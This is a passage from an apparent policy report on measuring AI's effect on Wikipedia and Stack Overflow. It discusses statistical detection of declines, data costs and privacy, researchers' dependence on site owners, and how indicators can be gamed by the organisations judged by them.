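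Caution, though, delays the discovery of a slow decline. Suppose 10,000 people make a first edit to an encyclopedia each month, and 500 of them are still active 60 days later. If AI reduces that number by 5%, to 475, comparing one month before the drop with one month after would not reveal it, because chance alone can easily produce a difference of 60. Over a full year on each side, the totals would be 6,000 and 5,700. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 210, so the loss of 300 would be visible. Small declines in recruitment therefore take about a year to detect, even with complete data.

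After an alarm, analysts should check whether the measurement method has changed, repeat the count at a fixed age and check the comparison sites before they ask what caused the decline. If the programme publishes each of these steps, readers can see how many alarms were false.

### Cost, privacy and access

Counting takes little storage or computing power. Four network-wide dumps a year, at 91.6 gigabytes each, fit on an ordinary hard drive. One person with a good computer can analyse the Stack Overflow dump. Mendhak, a programmer who has worked with it, found that it takes up about 70 gigabytes compressed and that its main table, with all questions and answers, expands to 105 gigabytes.

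Expert checks take more time. If two reviewers each spend five minutes on 300 claims from Wikipedia every quarter, the work takes 50 hours. With 80% of claims supported by their sources, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, so a fall to 78% would go unnoticed. Halving the margin would take four times as many claims, or 200 hours a quarter. Combining the results from four quarters would achieve the same reduction without extra reviewing, but it would take a year.

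Most indicators need only totals. Poleg's dashboard, for example, stores no names or text. To measure retention, however, researchers have to follow individual accounts for a year. They can limit the privacy risk by deleting the list of accounts once they have calculated the results, and by publishing those results only for whole cohorts.

Data on readers are more sensitive, since a record of someone's reading can reveal an illness or a political view. Leaving small counts out of the clickstream protects readers but creates gaps. Another method is to add a small random number to each count before releasing it. If 500,000 articles have 100 visits each and the random error is typically 5 visits, the error is noticeable in any one article's count but mostly cancels out in the total, which is typically off by about 3,500 visits out of 50 million. This method could make it safer to publish visits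 by country, which would greatly improve studies of AI search summaries.

Researchers who need raw records could work in an enclave, a secure computer system that lets them analyse data without taking it away. ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, runs one for social media research and reviews results before researchers export them. A new user pays $1,000 to start and $371 a month, according to ICPSR's *SOMAR Newsletter* (2026), so the first full year costs $5,452. That is affordable for a funded programme but not for many of the people who now check these figures in their spare time.

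Monitoring depends on the sites' owners, which is a harder problem than funding. Stack Exchange stopped one data release, required users to fill in a form for later ones and, according to volunteers, altered the contents. It has also announced four new restrictions on automated access, although it expected them to affect few community tools. The Wikimedia Foundation has been more open, but only it can run the old bot filter alongside a new one before the logs expire.

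A programme can reduce this dependence by keeping its own dated copies in more than one place, but some information still has to come from the owners. Stack Overflow's staff already know what share of questions users close each month, so publishing monthly totals of closed and deleted questions would take the company very little work and would remove one of the largest uncertainties in the public count. The totals would not give AI developers the content that the company has a commercial reason to keep from them.

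### When an indicator becomes a target

People who are judged by a number find ways to improve it, whether or not the thing it measures improves. Stack Overflow could raise its question count by deleting fewer bad questions. A company that wants more engagement can allow opinion-based posts and count questions, answers, comments and replies together. An editing campaign on Wikipedia could bring in thousands of new accounts that never make a second edit.

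The Wikimedia Foundation could meet its 2026 target for pageviews from Google in two ways, neither of them dishonest. It could make articles more useful to searchers, or it could spread the same information over more pages so that each reader opens several, which would raise pageviews without bringing back any readers.

Pairing indicators makes this harder. A count of newcomers should appear next to the number who stay, and a count of questions next to the share that experts consider new and useful. The programme should also have outsiders draw the sample for expert checks after the period has ended, so that nobody can prepare the items in advance. The method can still be public.

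The organisation that runs a site shouldn't be the only one to define its indicators or set the thresholds for alarm. Stack Overflow's company sells access to its content, and the Wikimedia Foundation raises money from the public, so both have reasons to prefer some figures over others. Outside researchers also have an incentive to find a dramatic decline, because it attracts more attention than a stable series. Publishing the definitions, thresholds and comparison sites before the data arrive makes it harder for any of them to choose measures that favour the result they want.
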